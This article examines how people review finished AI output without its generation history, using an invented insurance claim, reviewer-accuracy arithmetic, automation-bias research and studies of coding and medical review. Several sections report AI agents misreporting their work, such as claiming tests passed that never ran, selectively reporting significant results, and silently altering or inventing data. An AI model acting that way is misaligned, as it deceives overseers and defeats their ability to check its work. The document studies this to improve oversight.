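# How people review AI-produced work when they cannot see how it was made

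## What does a reviewer see when an AI output arrives without its history?

In human review of AI output, a person approves, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. Programmers review code that an AI tool wrote, doctors sign notes that software drafted from a recorded consultation, and lawyers put their names to filings that a chatbot helped write. Often the reviewer sees only the *finished output*, meaning the report, code, answer or recommendation. Its *generation history* is everything that led to it: the instructions, the documents the system retrieved, its calls to other programs, intermediate results, discarded attempts and any edits people made.

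AI agents have widened the distance between the two. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, choosing each step as it goes and using tools such as searches, databases and calculators. People mostly look at the work once it is over. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which software developers did little real-time monitoring of their coding agents and relied more on review afterwards.

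### An insurance claim

Take an invented case. A pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen, and the customer sends the insurer a claim form, a repair invoice for £5,200 and two photographs. The insurer's AI agent then does the following:

1. It reads the form, the invoice and one photograph. The file with the other photograph does not open.
2. It searches the policy database and finds two documents for this customer, last year's policy and this year's renewal.
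3. It opens last year's policy and takes from it an excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears) of £350. The renewal raised the excess to £600.
4. It calculates the sum payable, discards a first attempt that counted the tax twice, and arrives at £4,850.
5. It writes a one-page recommendation.

A claims officer must approve that page before any money goes out. She sees the customer's name and policy number, two sentences on the damage, the invoice total, the excess, a paragraph on why the policy covers burst pipes, and the recommended payment. She does not see that there were two policy documents, that the agent never opened the photograph, or that it discarded a calculation. The correct payment is £4,600. The subtraction on the page is correct, but the agent opened the wrong document two steps earlier. An error made at an earlier step and carried into the finished output is called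 an *upstream error*.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an insurance claims system in which the human reviewer starts from a summary written by an AI agent. The system launched in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven agents divide the work, including one each for coverage, weather, fraud and payout. An audit agent then summarises the other agents' decisions for the reviewer, who decides on the payment. The steps before human review take less than five minutes. Allianz's later *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers and that the company trains staff to challenge the AI's recommendations.

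### Three ways to lose the history

Some of the history is never recorded. A *trace* is a stored record of the steps an AI system took, and developers do not agree on what it should include. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents a research assistant that logs its own runs, cites a survey that found no shared scheme. In *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from agents running on the code-hosting site GitHub, some logs give the path and size of the file holding the agent's instructions but not its full text. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that research agents' logs list queries, retrieved papers and executed code but do not link each claim to its evidence. In the insurance case, a log could show that the agent opened last year's policy but not why it chose that one. Many models write out a *reasoning trace* before they answer, but that text may not describe how the model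 computed the answer, so storing it only partly fills the gap.

Often a record of how the AI produced its output exists, but the reviewer does not get it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed traces of actions along with visible reasoning, and six gave summarised reasoning without the detailed tool record. For many of the business products, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. Developers build traces mainly for their own debugging, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found several systems with detailed technical records but no equivalent for the person whose account or transaction the agent had changed. Default settings can also hide the record. When users of the coding tool Claude Code complained on the forum Hacker News that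 they could no longer see which files it was reading, bcherny, who leads the product, replied that full file paths were now in its "verbose mode". Once someone copies an agent's answer into an email or a report, nothing in the text leads back to the logs, as *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) observes.

Reviewers who cannot see the trace usually get the agent's own account of its work instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) matched the claims in agents' closing reports against logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 real coding sessions with developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. But some reports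 also contained unsupported claims. One stated that all tests passed, though the agent had only searched through the test files and had run no test. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. An incomplete report is not a useful warning sign either, because reports from sessions whose code the developer later changed were only 1.6 percentage points less complete. These figures may not carry over to claims handling, since all the sessions involved coding and 83 percent used a single tool.

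A full log is hard to review because it is so long. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured 3,973 raw records of agents repairing software, which averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters each, several times the length of a long novel. In the same study, five people had ten minutes to find runs with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times, among 25 records in a plain text viewer. They got two of their 25 combined attempts right. With the paper's graphical viewer they got 21 right, though everyone used it second and the tasks suited visual search. Shortening the log would solve only part of the problem. *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers trying to make sense of long agent runs, notes that a log follows the order of events, so a reader who wants to compare two findings or recover a direction the agent abandoned has to hunt through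 distant entries.

This distinction affects which fix will work. A link to the log would help the officer if a log exists and she has time to read it. It would not recover instructions that nobody stored, and it would help very little when there are 35,000 lines to read.

### Hidden process and hidden authorship

The claims officer knows that an AI wrote the page in front of her, but not how it did so. The customer who later receives a letter she signed may not know that AI was involved at all. A reviewer can also see how something works without knowing that an AI made it, as when a spreadsheet has every formula open to inspection but no sign that an agent built it. AI authorship is often hidden. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

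*Provenance* covers both matters, since it is information on where an output and each of its parts came from and who or what changed them. Knowing who wrote a passage does not reveal how it was made. Nian and colleagues propose that each agent in a team slightly skew its choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor who holds the keys can tell from the text alone which agent wrote which passage. The method could confirm that the insurer's agent wrote the sentence about the excess on the insurance page, but it would not show which policy the agent had read.

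### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose the officer receives 100 recommendations in January, and a later audit finds that 20 of them were wrong.

| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer rejects | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Officer approves | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Her *detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects (12 of 20, or 60 percent). Her *false alarm rate* is the share of right recommendations she rejects (16 of 80, or 20 percent). Her *acceptance rate* is the share of all recommendations she approves (72 percent). *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI output, which she did with 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Her overall accuracy, which counts both the wrong recommendations she rejects and the right ones she approves, is 76 percent.

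By June she trusts the agent. Again 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, but she now rejects only 6 of those, along with 10 of the 80 right ones.

| | January | June | If she approved everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate | 72% | 84% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Wrong payments approved | 8 | 14 | 20 |

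Her detection rate has halved, but her accuracy is unchanged because she missed six more errors and raised six fewer false alarms. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, accuracy is *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*). Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one here, so a 7.5-point fall in false alarms offsets a 30-point fall in detection. If only 5 percent of recommendations were wrong, a fall of about 1.6 points in false alarms would be enough. So the better the AI, the less we can tell about the reviewer from overall accuracy, and an officer who approves everything can score higher than one who reads carefully.

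The detection rate is no better on its own, since an officer who rejected everything would score 100 percent. Measuring *discrimination*, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, requires both rates. The insurer also needs an audit to fill in the columns of the first table, because its files show how many recommendations the officer approved but not which approvals were wrong.

### Commission, omission and automation bias

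Well before language models existed, research on pilots and control rooms divided the mistakes people make with automated help into two kinds. An *error of commission* is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An *error of omission* is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. The officer commits an error of commission if she approves the £350 excess. She would commit an error of omission if the second photograph showed damage to a neighbouring room and she never asked about it because the page does not mention it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, makes the same distinction for software. A reviewer may accept a routine that duplicates an existing one, or fail to notice that a test is missing.

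In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong advice. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and responded to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The group with the aid also followed its wrong advice in an average of 3.92 of six cases, and only one student never followed it. Over all 100 events, though, this group gave more correct responses, 88.67 against 83.68, so an employer who saw only the totals would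 have concluded that the aid made people more reliable.

These errors reflect *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence. People can show this bias even when they underrate the machine, as the students did when they followed an aid that they thought was right about 82 percent of the time and was actually right 94 percent of the time. An officer at a desk has more time than the students, who were watching a fast-moving screen. But the students had the contradicting gauge in front of them, whereas the officer would have to look for the renewal.

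### Why the supervisor is badly placed

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why people supervise automated systems poorly, based on process plants with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the machine and handle whatever they could not automate. In her account, people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may no longer be one. Operators who run a process by hand know its current state from their own recent predictions and decisions, but someone monitoring it has to work out that state from scratch when something goes wrong. Finally, if the computer is there because it decides better than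 a person, the person has no good standard for checking it and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

A later experiment supports the point about the missing picture. In 1995 Endsley and a colleague had an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, take over a navigation task and then fail. People who had a poorer grasp of the situation were slower to decide once they were on their own, a problem known as being "out of the loop". The researchers attributed the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, and how much people lost depended on how much control they had kept.

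Not all of this applies to someone approving finished documents. The half-hour limit concerns watching a screen for rare events, whereas a claims officer reads one case after another at roughly her own pace. The loss of skill and of a working picture applies better. An officer who used to look up the policy herself would have come across both versions, but one who only approves pages has no reason to look it up, and after a few years may not think to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Reviewers also can't count on noticing the loss, since programmers in an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), were often highly confident while missing defects.

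Bainbridge wrote that an operator can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer reaches them by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a result cannot trace back through the sequence of decisions to find where the disagreement begins. The claims officer has one page and no record of how the figure was reached, so she can disagree with the £4,850 only by working out the claim herself.

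## Which errors can be found in the finished output, and which leave no sign in it?

A reviewer can find an error by reading the output only if the error changed something on the page and the reviewer can tell what should be there instead. A claims officer could spend a whole morning on a recommendation that deducts the wrong excess and still approve it, because £350 is an ordinary excess and the subtraction is correct.

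### Four places where an error can show

The wrong excess in this table is the original case. The other three rows are variations on it.

| Where the error shows | Case | What the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the face of the page | The agent subtracts £350 from £5,200 and writes £4,950 | The page |
| To someone with outside knowledge | The agent accepts a £5,200 invoice for a repair that local plumbers do for about £1,500 | Experience of local prices |
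| Only against the source | The page gives an excess of £350, and the renewal policy has £600 | The renewal policy |
| Only in the trace | The agent runs the insurer's fraud check three times, describing the damage differently each time, gets two warnings and one pass, and reports the pass | A log of the run |

An error's place in the table depends partly on who is reading. An officer who remembers that the company raised the excess on every home policy in the spring would question the £350 figure without opening anything, but a colleague in her first week would not.

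Checking a figure against its cited source can miss an error if the page cites the wrong source. If the agent links its figure to last year's policy, the officer who follows the link finds £350, the same figure as on the page. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) took 74 correct results from scientific programs and made a faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed somewhere, and in the other 25 all three contained the same wrong number. A program that matched every number in the report to its cited source flagged all 49 inconsistent versions and none of the other 25. A language model that read the same files flagged 23 of those 25, with a sound reason in 21 cases. Usually it had recalculated the result from the code, in one case getting 1 where the report had 1,000. The model also flagged 12 of the 74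 correct versions, though eight of those flags pointed to real defects in how Dong had prepared the files. All the files were small, which makes recalculation easier. For the officer, recalculating means finding the policy in force and working out the claim again.

Errors visible only in the trace need not make the output wrong. If the photograph that the agent never opened showed nothing of interest, the payment would have been the same. *MASIF* (2026), which catalogued faults such as invented evidence and needless repeated searches in the traces of agent teams, found that a fault did not settle whether the final outcome was correct. So a run of correct payments does not show that the agent reads every file.

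Some errors appear in neither the output nor the log. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examined 76 places in the software around a set of agents to determine where an error at each would become visible. At 41, it would appear in the output files or stop the program. At three, the agent would not notice it but the log would record it. Eight were trivial settings. At the remaining 24, the error would be silent, and only someone reading the software's source code could find it. Many of these silent errors were harmless, but a few could hide a failed run.

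### Why careful reading has a limit

Suppose two customers have burst pipes and identical invoices. One has an excess of £350. The other has an excess of £600, but the agent opened her old policy, where it was £350. The two pages are the same apart from the names and policy numbers, so the officer can't tell from them which is wrong. The agent wrote both pages from the material it had during the run, so neither page can contain more information about an earlier error than that material did.

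Information theory has an exact form of this argument. Let *E* stand for whether an upstream error occurred, *T* for the complete trace and *O* for the finished output. If the agent produces the output from the trace alone, someone who already knew *T* would learn nothing further about *E* from *O*. The usual notation for this is a chain, *E* → *T* → *O*. The *mutual information* *I*(*E*; *O*) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing *O* reduces uncertainty about *E* on average. The *data-processing inequality* is then:

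*I*(*E*; *O*) ≤ *I*(*E*; *T*)

In the general wording of *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (2016), post-processing cannot increase the information content of a signal. The proof is short. We can split the information that *T* and *O* jointly carry about *E* in two ways, which must come to the same total:

*I*(*E*; *T*) + *I*(*E*; *O* | *T*) = *I*(*E*; *O*) + *I*(*E*; *T* | *O*)

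The vertical bar means "given that we already know". The second term on the left is zero, because the output adds nothing once we know the trace. No term can be negative, so *I*(*E*; *O*) can't be larger than *I*(*E*; *T*). The last term, *I*(*E*; *T* | *O*), is what a reviewer loses by seeing only the output.

Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations have the wrong excess, and £350 and £600 appear equally often on wrong and right pages. Before reading a page, the officer has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it is wrong. Reading it doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but a trace that lists both policy documents and shows which one the agent opened would remove it entirely. With only the pages, she can't do better than chance. If she rejects half of them, she will on average reject half of the wrong ones and half of the right ones, and however many she rejects, her detection rate will on average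 equal her false alarm rate. In January, her detection rate was three times her false alarm rate, so some of the errors she caught then must have been visible on the page or conflicted with something she knew.

The inequality applies only if *T* contains everything the agent used. Some stored logs leave out the agent's instructions. The page may then contain a clue that the log lacks, such as an odd phrase copied from the instructions, and a reviewer would do better with both than with the log alone.

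The officer's existing knowledge, *K*, is a separate source of information because it did not come through the agent. She cannot detect the error from the £350 figure alone, or from knowing only that this year's renewals raised the excess, but she can from the two together. The limit still applies when she has this knowledge. As long as the page depends only on the trace, *I*(*E*; *O* | *K*) ≤ *I*(*E*; *T* | *K*), so an expert with the trace has at least as much information about the error as the same expert without it. Opening the renewal policy or phoning the plumber also adds to *K*. The limit applies to what a reviewer can learn from reading the page, not to what she learns by looking things up elsewhere.

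### Where the argument stops

The inequality counts information as available even if no human being could extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. By the standard measure it carries as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a person can use only the plain text. They therefore define usable information relative to 𝒱, the set of prediction methods a particular reader has:

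*I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*𝒱(*Y*) − *H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*𝒱 is the smallest average prediction error any method in 𝒱 can achieve, first without *X* and then with it. By this measure, processing can increase information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds, however, that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

A single line, "two policies found, older one used", would help the officer far more than a log of 35,000 lines, even though it contains far less information. The data-processing inequality implies that someone or something has to take that line from the log, because nobody could write it from the page, but it doesn't imply that the officer should be given the raw log.

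Xu and colleagues also assume that extra material never hurts, because a reader can always ignore it. This is reasonable for a computer program, but a tired officer may struggle to follow a long log and do worse than she would have with the page alone.

Evidence of an error can be visible and still go unused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where errors entered agents' runs. In 68 of the runs it examined (72 percent), the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. The agents acted on that evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These figures cover agents reviewing evidence in their own runs, so they don't estimate what people would miss.

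### Twenty analyses of nothing

Selective reporting is the clearest case of an error that leaves no sign in the finished output. Suppose the insurer asks an agent whether a new repair contractor has reduced repeat claims, when in fact the contractor has made no difference anywhere. The agent compares repeat claims before and after the change in each of 20 regions, using a 5 percent significance test, which noise alone will pass one time in 20. It finds a "significant" fall in one region and reports only that region.

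The chance that a single test of noise fails to pass is 0.95. The chance that 20 independent tests all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, do the same calculation for genetic studies and get a 99.4 percent chance of at least one false positive in 100 tests. The calculation assumes independent tests, which is reasonable for separate regions with separate customers. Twenty ways of analysing the same customers would overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, though still above 5 percent. In the simulations in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, the false positive rate stayed at 5 percent only with a single method of preparing the data and rose steadily as the number of methods grew.

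The agent's report looks much like one from an honest analyst who chose that region in advance, ran one test and happened to get a false positive. Both give the region, the number of claims, the method and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Both calculations are correct and can be reproduced from that region's data. If the agent works through the regions and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, that p-value is distributed between 0 and 0.05 exactly as the honest analyst's is. If it tests all 20 and reports the smallest, its p-value will tend to be lower. About 28 percent of such reports would have a p-value below 0.01, compared with 20 percent of the honest false positives. When there is no real effect, the honest analyst produces a report like this 5 percent of the time and the agent 64 percent. A reader can't tell which figure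 applies without the number of regions tried, which the agent left out.

Agents search for a significant result on their own when someone asks them for something interesting. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" from each. A test chosen in advance would be significant in about 5 percent of the trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 percent. Many of the reports mentioned the search somewhere, but between 31 and 85 percent of the significant ones, depending on the agent, opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding.

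In one logged run, GPT-6-Luna used real survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although it had earlier described the extra regressions as a "breadth check" that would not drive its decision. A reviewer with the log could count the six regressions, but that would not fully solve the problem, because the agent might have tried other analyses had the data looked different. Agents' own counts are also erratic. Over 200 runs on shuffled versions of one dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol gave the number of tests as anything from 12 to 1,252.

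Inspecting the chosen analysis would not have shown that its statistical significance influenced the agent's choice. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna redo a study of minimum wages about 3,000 times on random parts of the data. An AI reviewer judged 98.5 percent of the resulting analyses methodologically sound. Yet the agent returned to its original analysis in 12.6 percent of the reruns where the data made that analysis look at least as significant as before, and in only 7.2 percent of the others. In the simulated trials, their correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98 to 5.1 percent but required 640 reruns per finding. Rerunning produces new evidence, so it can reveal what neither the report nor the log contains, but it requires a working copy of the agent and the data.

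How strongly agents select results depends on the model and the request. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant result and showed no measurable selection. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two agents to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the expected direction rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for the other, both within the margin of error. The first agent mainly adjusted its verdict to favor the hypothesis, in one run accepting a p-value of 0.10 as sufficient. A careful reader can catch this because the report includes both the p-value and the verdict.

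### What a research paper reveals about the research

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) compares what an auditor can find in a finished paper with what it can find when it also has the logs and code. The researchers studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which design and run machine learning experiments and write the papers. To stop the systems relying on remembered results, the researchers invented a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. They then tested the systems for four faults.

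*Inappropriate benchmark selection* means choosing test problems that make the method look good. Each system had to pick four datasets from a randomly ordered list of 20, which varied in difficulty and had coded names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4 percent of 945 runs. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty tiers when it could see the best earlier scores, compared with 18.0 percent when it could not.

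*Data leakage* means letting a model learn from the data meant for its final test. The researchers gave 20 or 30 percent of the test examples the wrong label, so that a score well above 80 or 70 percent would be suspicious. They ran each system 20 times and found no leakage. Unexpectedly, though, they found that in two runs of Agent Laboratory and five of The AI Scientist v2, the system had used only part of the data or made up its own. Three of those runs produced a score of 100 percent. Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change of data, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't either. Readers would have had to know about the false labels to see that 100 percent was impossible rather than an excellent result.

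*Metric misuse* means reporting whichever measure of success looks best. Luo and colleagues devised two equally valid measures and arranged the test data so that the two gave conflicting results. They found no sign that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 favoured the measure that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted its own measures.

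*Post-hoc selection bias*, the fault in the contractor example, means running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test result. The researchers gave each system's internal scoring step five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training results had the worst test result. Agent Laboratory chose that experiment in 78.5 percent of 200 trials before the swap and 43.5 percent after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82.0 to 31.5 percent. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training results before the swap, but chose it 49.0 percent of the time once it had the best test score.

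To compare the documents, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with it and half without. Where a fault was rare or absent, they inserted it by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given written rules on what to look for and audited each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Paper alone: accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Paper, logs and code: accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
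|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged 47.0 percent of the faulty projects and 44.3 percent of the sound ones, which is close to guessing. Adding the logs and code widened the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 48.3. The gain on data leakage partly reflects how the researchers made the examples. They introduced the leak by changing the code and logs, and they mention no matching change to the paper. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers could not have contained any sign of the leak. Some real leaks would also leave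 no sign in the paper, but others might produce an implausibly good score.

The auditor also raised many false alarms, even when it had all the materials. With a detection rate of 78.3 percent and a false alarm rate of 30.0 percent, only about 22 percent of its flags would be right if one project in ten had a fault. Because the auditor always received the logs and code together, their separate contributions can't be determined from these figures.

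Other research teams have also found faults in code or logs that were not visible in the finished product. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the researchers discovered a flaw in the software running one of their agents only by analysing the logs after the evaluation was complete. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist who compared reviews of a published paper credited an AI reviewer with finding a bias in the code that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". In *FARS* (2026), Tang, Sun and colleagues, whose system wrote 166 research papers, give a general reason: the agent both runs the experiment and reports on it, so a quiet change to the criteria for success is hard to detect afterwards.

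Luo and colleagues used a language model as the auditor, so their study measures what can be detected from the documents rather than what people notice. A stronger model or a specialist might detect more from the paper, and a person with only an afternoon might detect much less from the logs. Measuring what people notice requires experiments with people, such as the one in which Wu and colleagues had users review agent runs with and without a workflow graph.

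## How often do reviewers catch errors in finished AI work?

Reviewers in recent experiments caught roughly a third to a half of the errors in finished AI work, and most of these were errors they had the means to find. Researchers have to know which outputs are wrong to calculate a detection rate, so they usually plant the errors themselves or choose outputs whose faults they have already confirmed.

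### A coding agent with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, following each review step by step to see where it failed. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote functions for jobs such as merging class timetables and adding up members' charges. The researchers controlled what the agent wrote, and in two tasks its code was correct. In two more, the code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automated checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the other two, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

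Participants had all the requirements and code. They could edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. So they could have found the silent defects, unlike the wrong excess in the insurance claim, which left no sign on the page. In the billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds, and anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

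Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. The researchers traced where each of the 71 reviews ended:

| Where the review ended | Tasks | Defect fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 | No |
| Further checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | No |
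| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 | No |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | No |
| The participant fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 | Yes |
| The participant fixed the defect some other way | 2 | Yes |

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent, and left it unfixed in 43. (The paper's text attributes the last two fixes to reading and editing the code, but a caption attributes only one of them that way.) In four of the 43, the participant had noticed the defect, so the share noticed was 32 of 71, or 45 percent. But 39 percent is the better measure of what review achieved, because a defect that someone notices but doesn't repair remains in the work.

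Laziness explains little of this, since participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Yet 29 of the 43 misses happened because the participant never tested any specific requirement. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, while another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tried that case, and saw it fail. When a test did expose the defect, participants recognised it in 30 of 35 tasks, so the main difficulty was deciding what to test.

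Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second round of tasks, average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, at 4.14 for fixes and 3.49 for misses. These ratings helped mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings.

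Tasks with a fixed defect took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 minutes for those with a missed one. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the figures don't show whether people who spend longer reviewing find more. The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 16.7 percent among the six beginners to 39.1 percent among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1 percent among the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

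Whether participants fixed a defect depended at least as much on the defect as on the participant. Nine of 12 fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed an error in the timetable task, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. The overall rate of 39 percent is an average over six defects, so it depends on which defects the researchers chose.

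A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is only suggestive, because six people contributed to the second figure and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks. Together, these counts give 13 fixes in 35 tasks after a visible failure, or 37 percent, although the paper reports 40 percent, which would be 14. Either rate is close to the 39 percent for silent defects that came before a visible failure, so having seen one earlier made no overall difference.

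Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Part of this improvement may be specific to the experiment. One participant who had failed a task concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", which people have less reason to suspect in ordinary work.

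### Doctors, programmers and teachers

The programmers were mostly of intermediate skill and had nothing riding on the code. Doctors answering patients might be expected to do better. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 practising primary-care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

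- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Five noticed the error in the reply about the child, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Overall, the physicians caught the error in at most 26 of 80 reviews, or about a third. Yet 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe.

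The misspelling was visible on the page, and catching the error in the vaccination advice took outside knowledge, but the two most dangerous errors were omissions. The draft about the child was a reasonable reply to a parent whose child had a stomach virus. To see what was wrong with it, a physician had to form an independent view of the case, either before reading the draft or despite having read it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, makes the same point about omissions in AI-drafted notes, though it also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

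Neither the coding experiment nor the report on the physicians gives a false alarm rate, so neither measures how well reviewers tell correct work from incorrect work. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) measured both how often reviewers caught errors and how often they raised false alarms. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Eighty-six Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged whether AI-written assertions were correct for the functions they described. Half of the assertions were wrong. The errors were real mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than planted ones, though those models are now several generations old.

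The programmers identified 49.0 percent of the wrong assertions but also rejected 26.1 percent of the right ones. They did better than chance, but by less than the detection rate alone suggests. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was right or whether they had judged it correctly.

The hardest case involved a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, each listed once. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed if the first list contained a repeated item. Only 10 percent of those who saw it said it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it. As with the timetable, the reviewer had to think of an input they hadn't been given.

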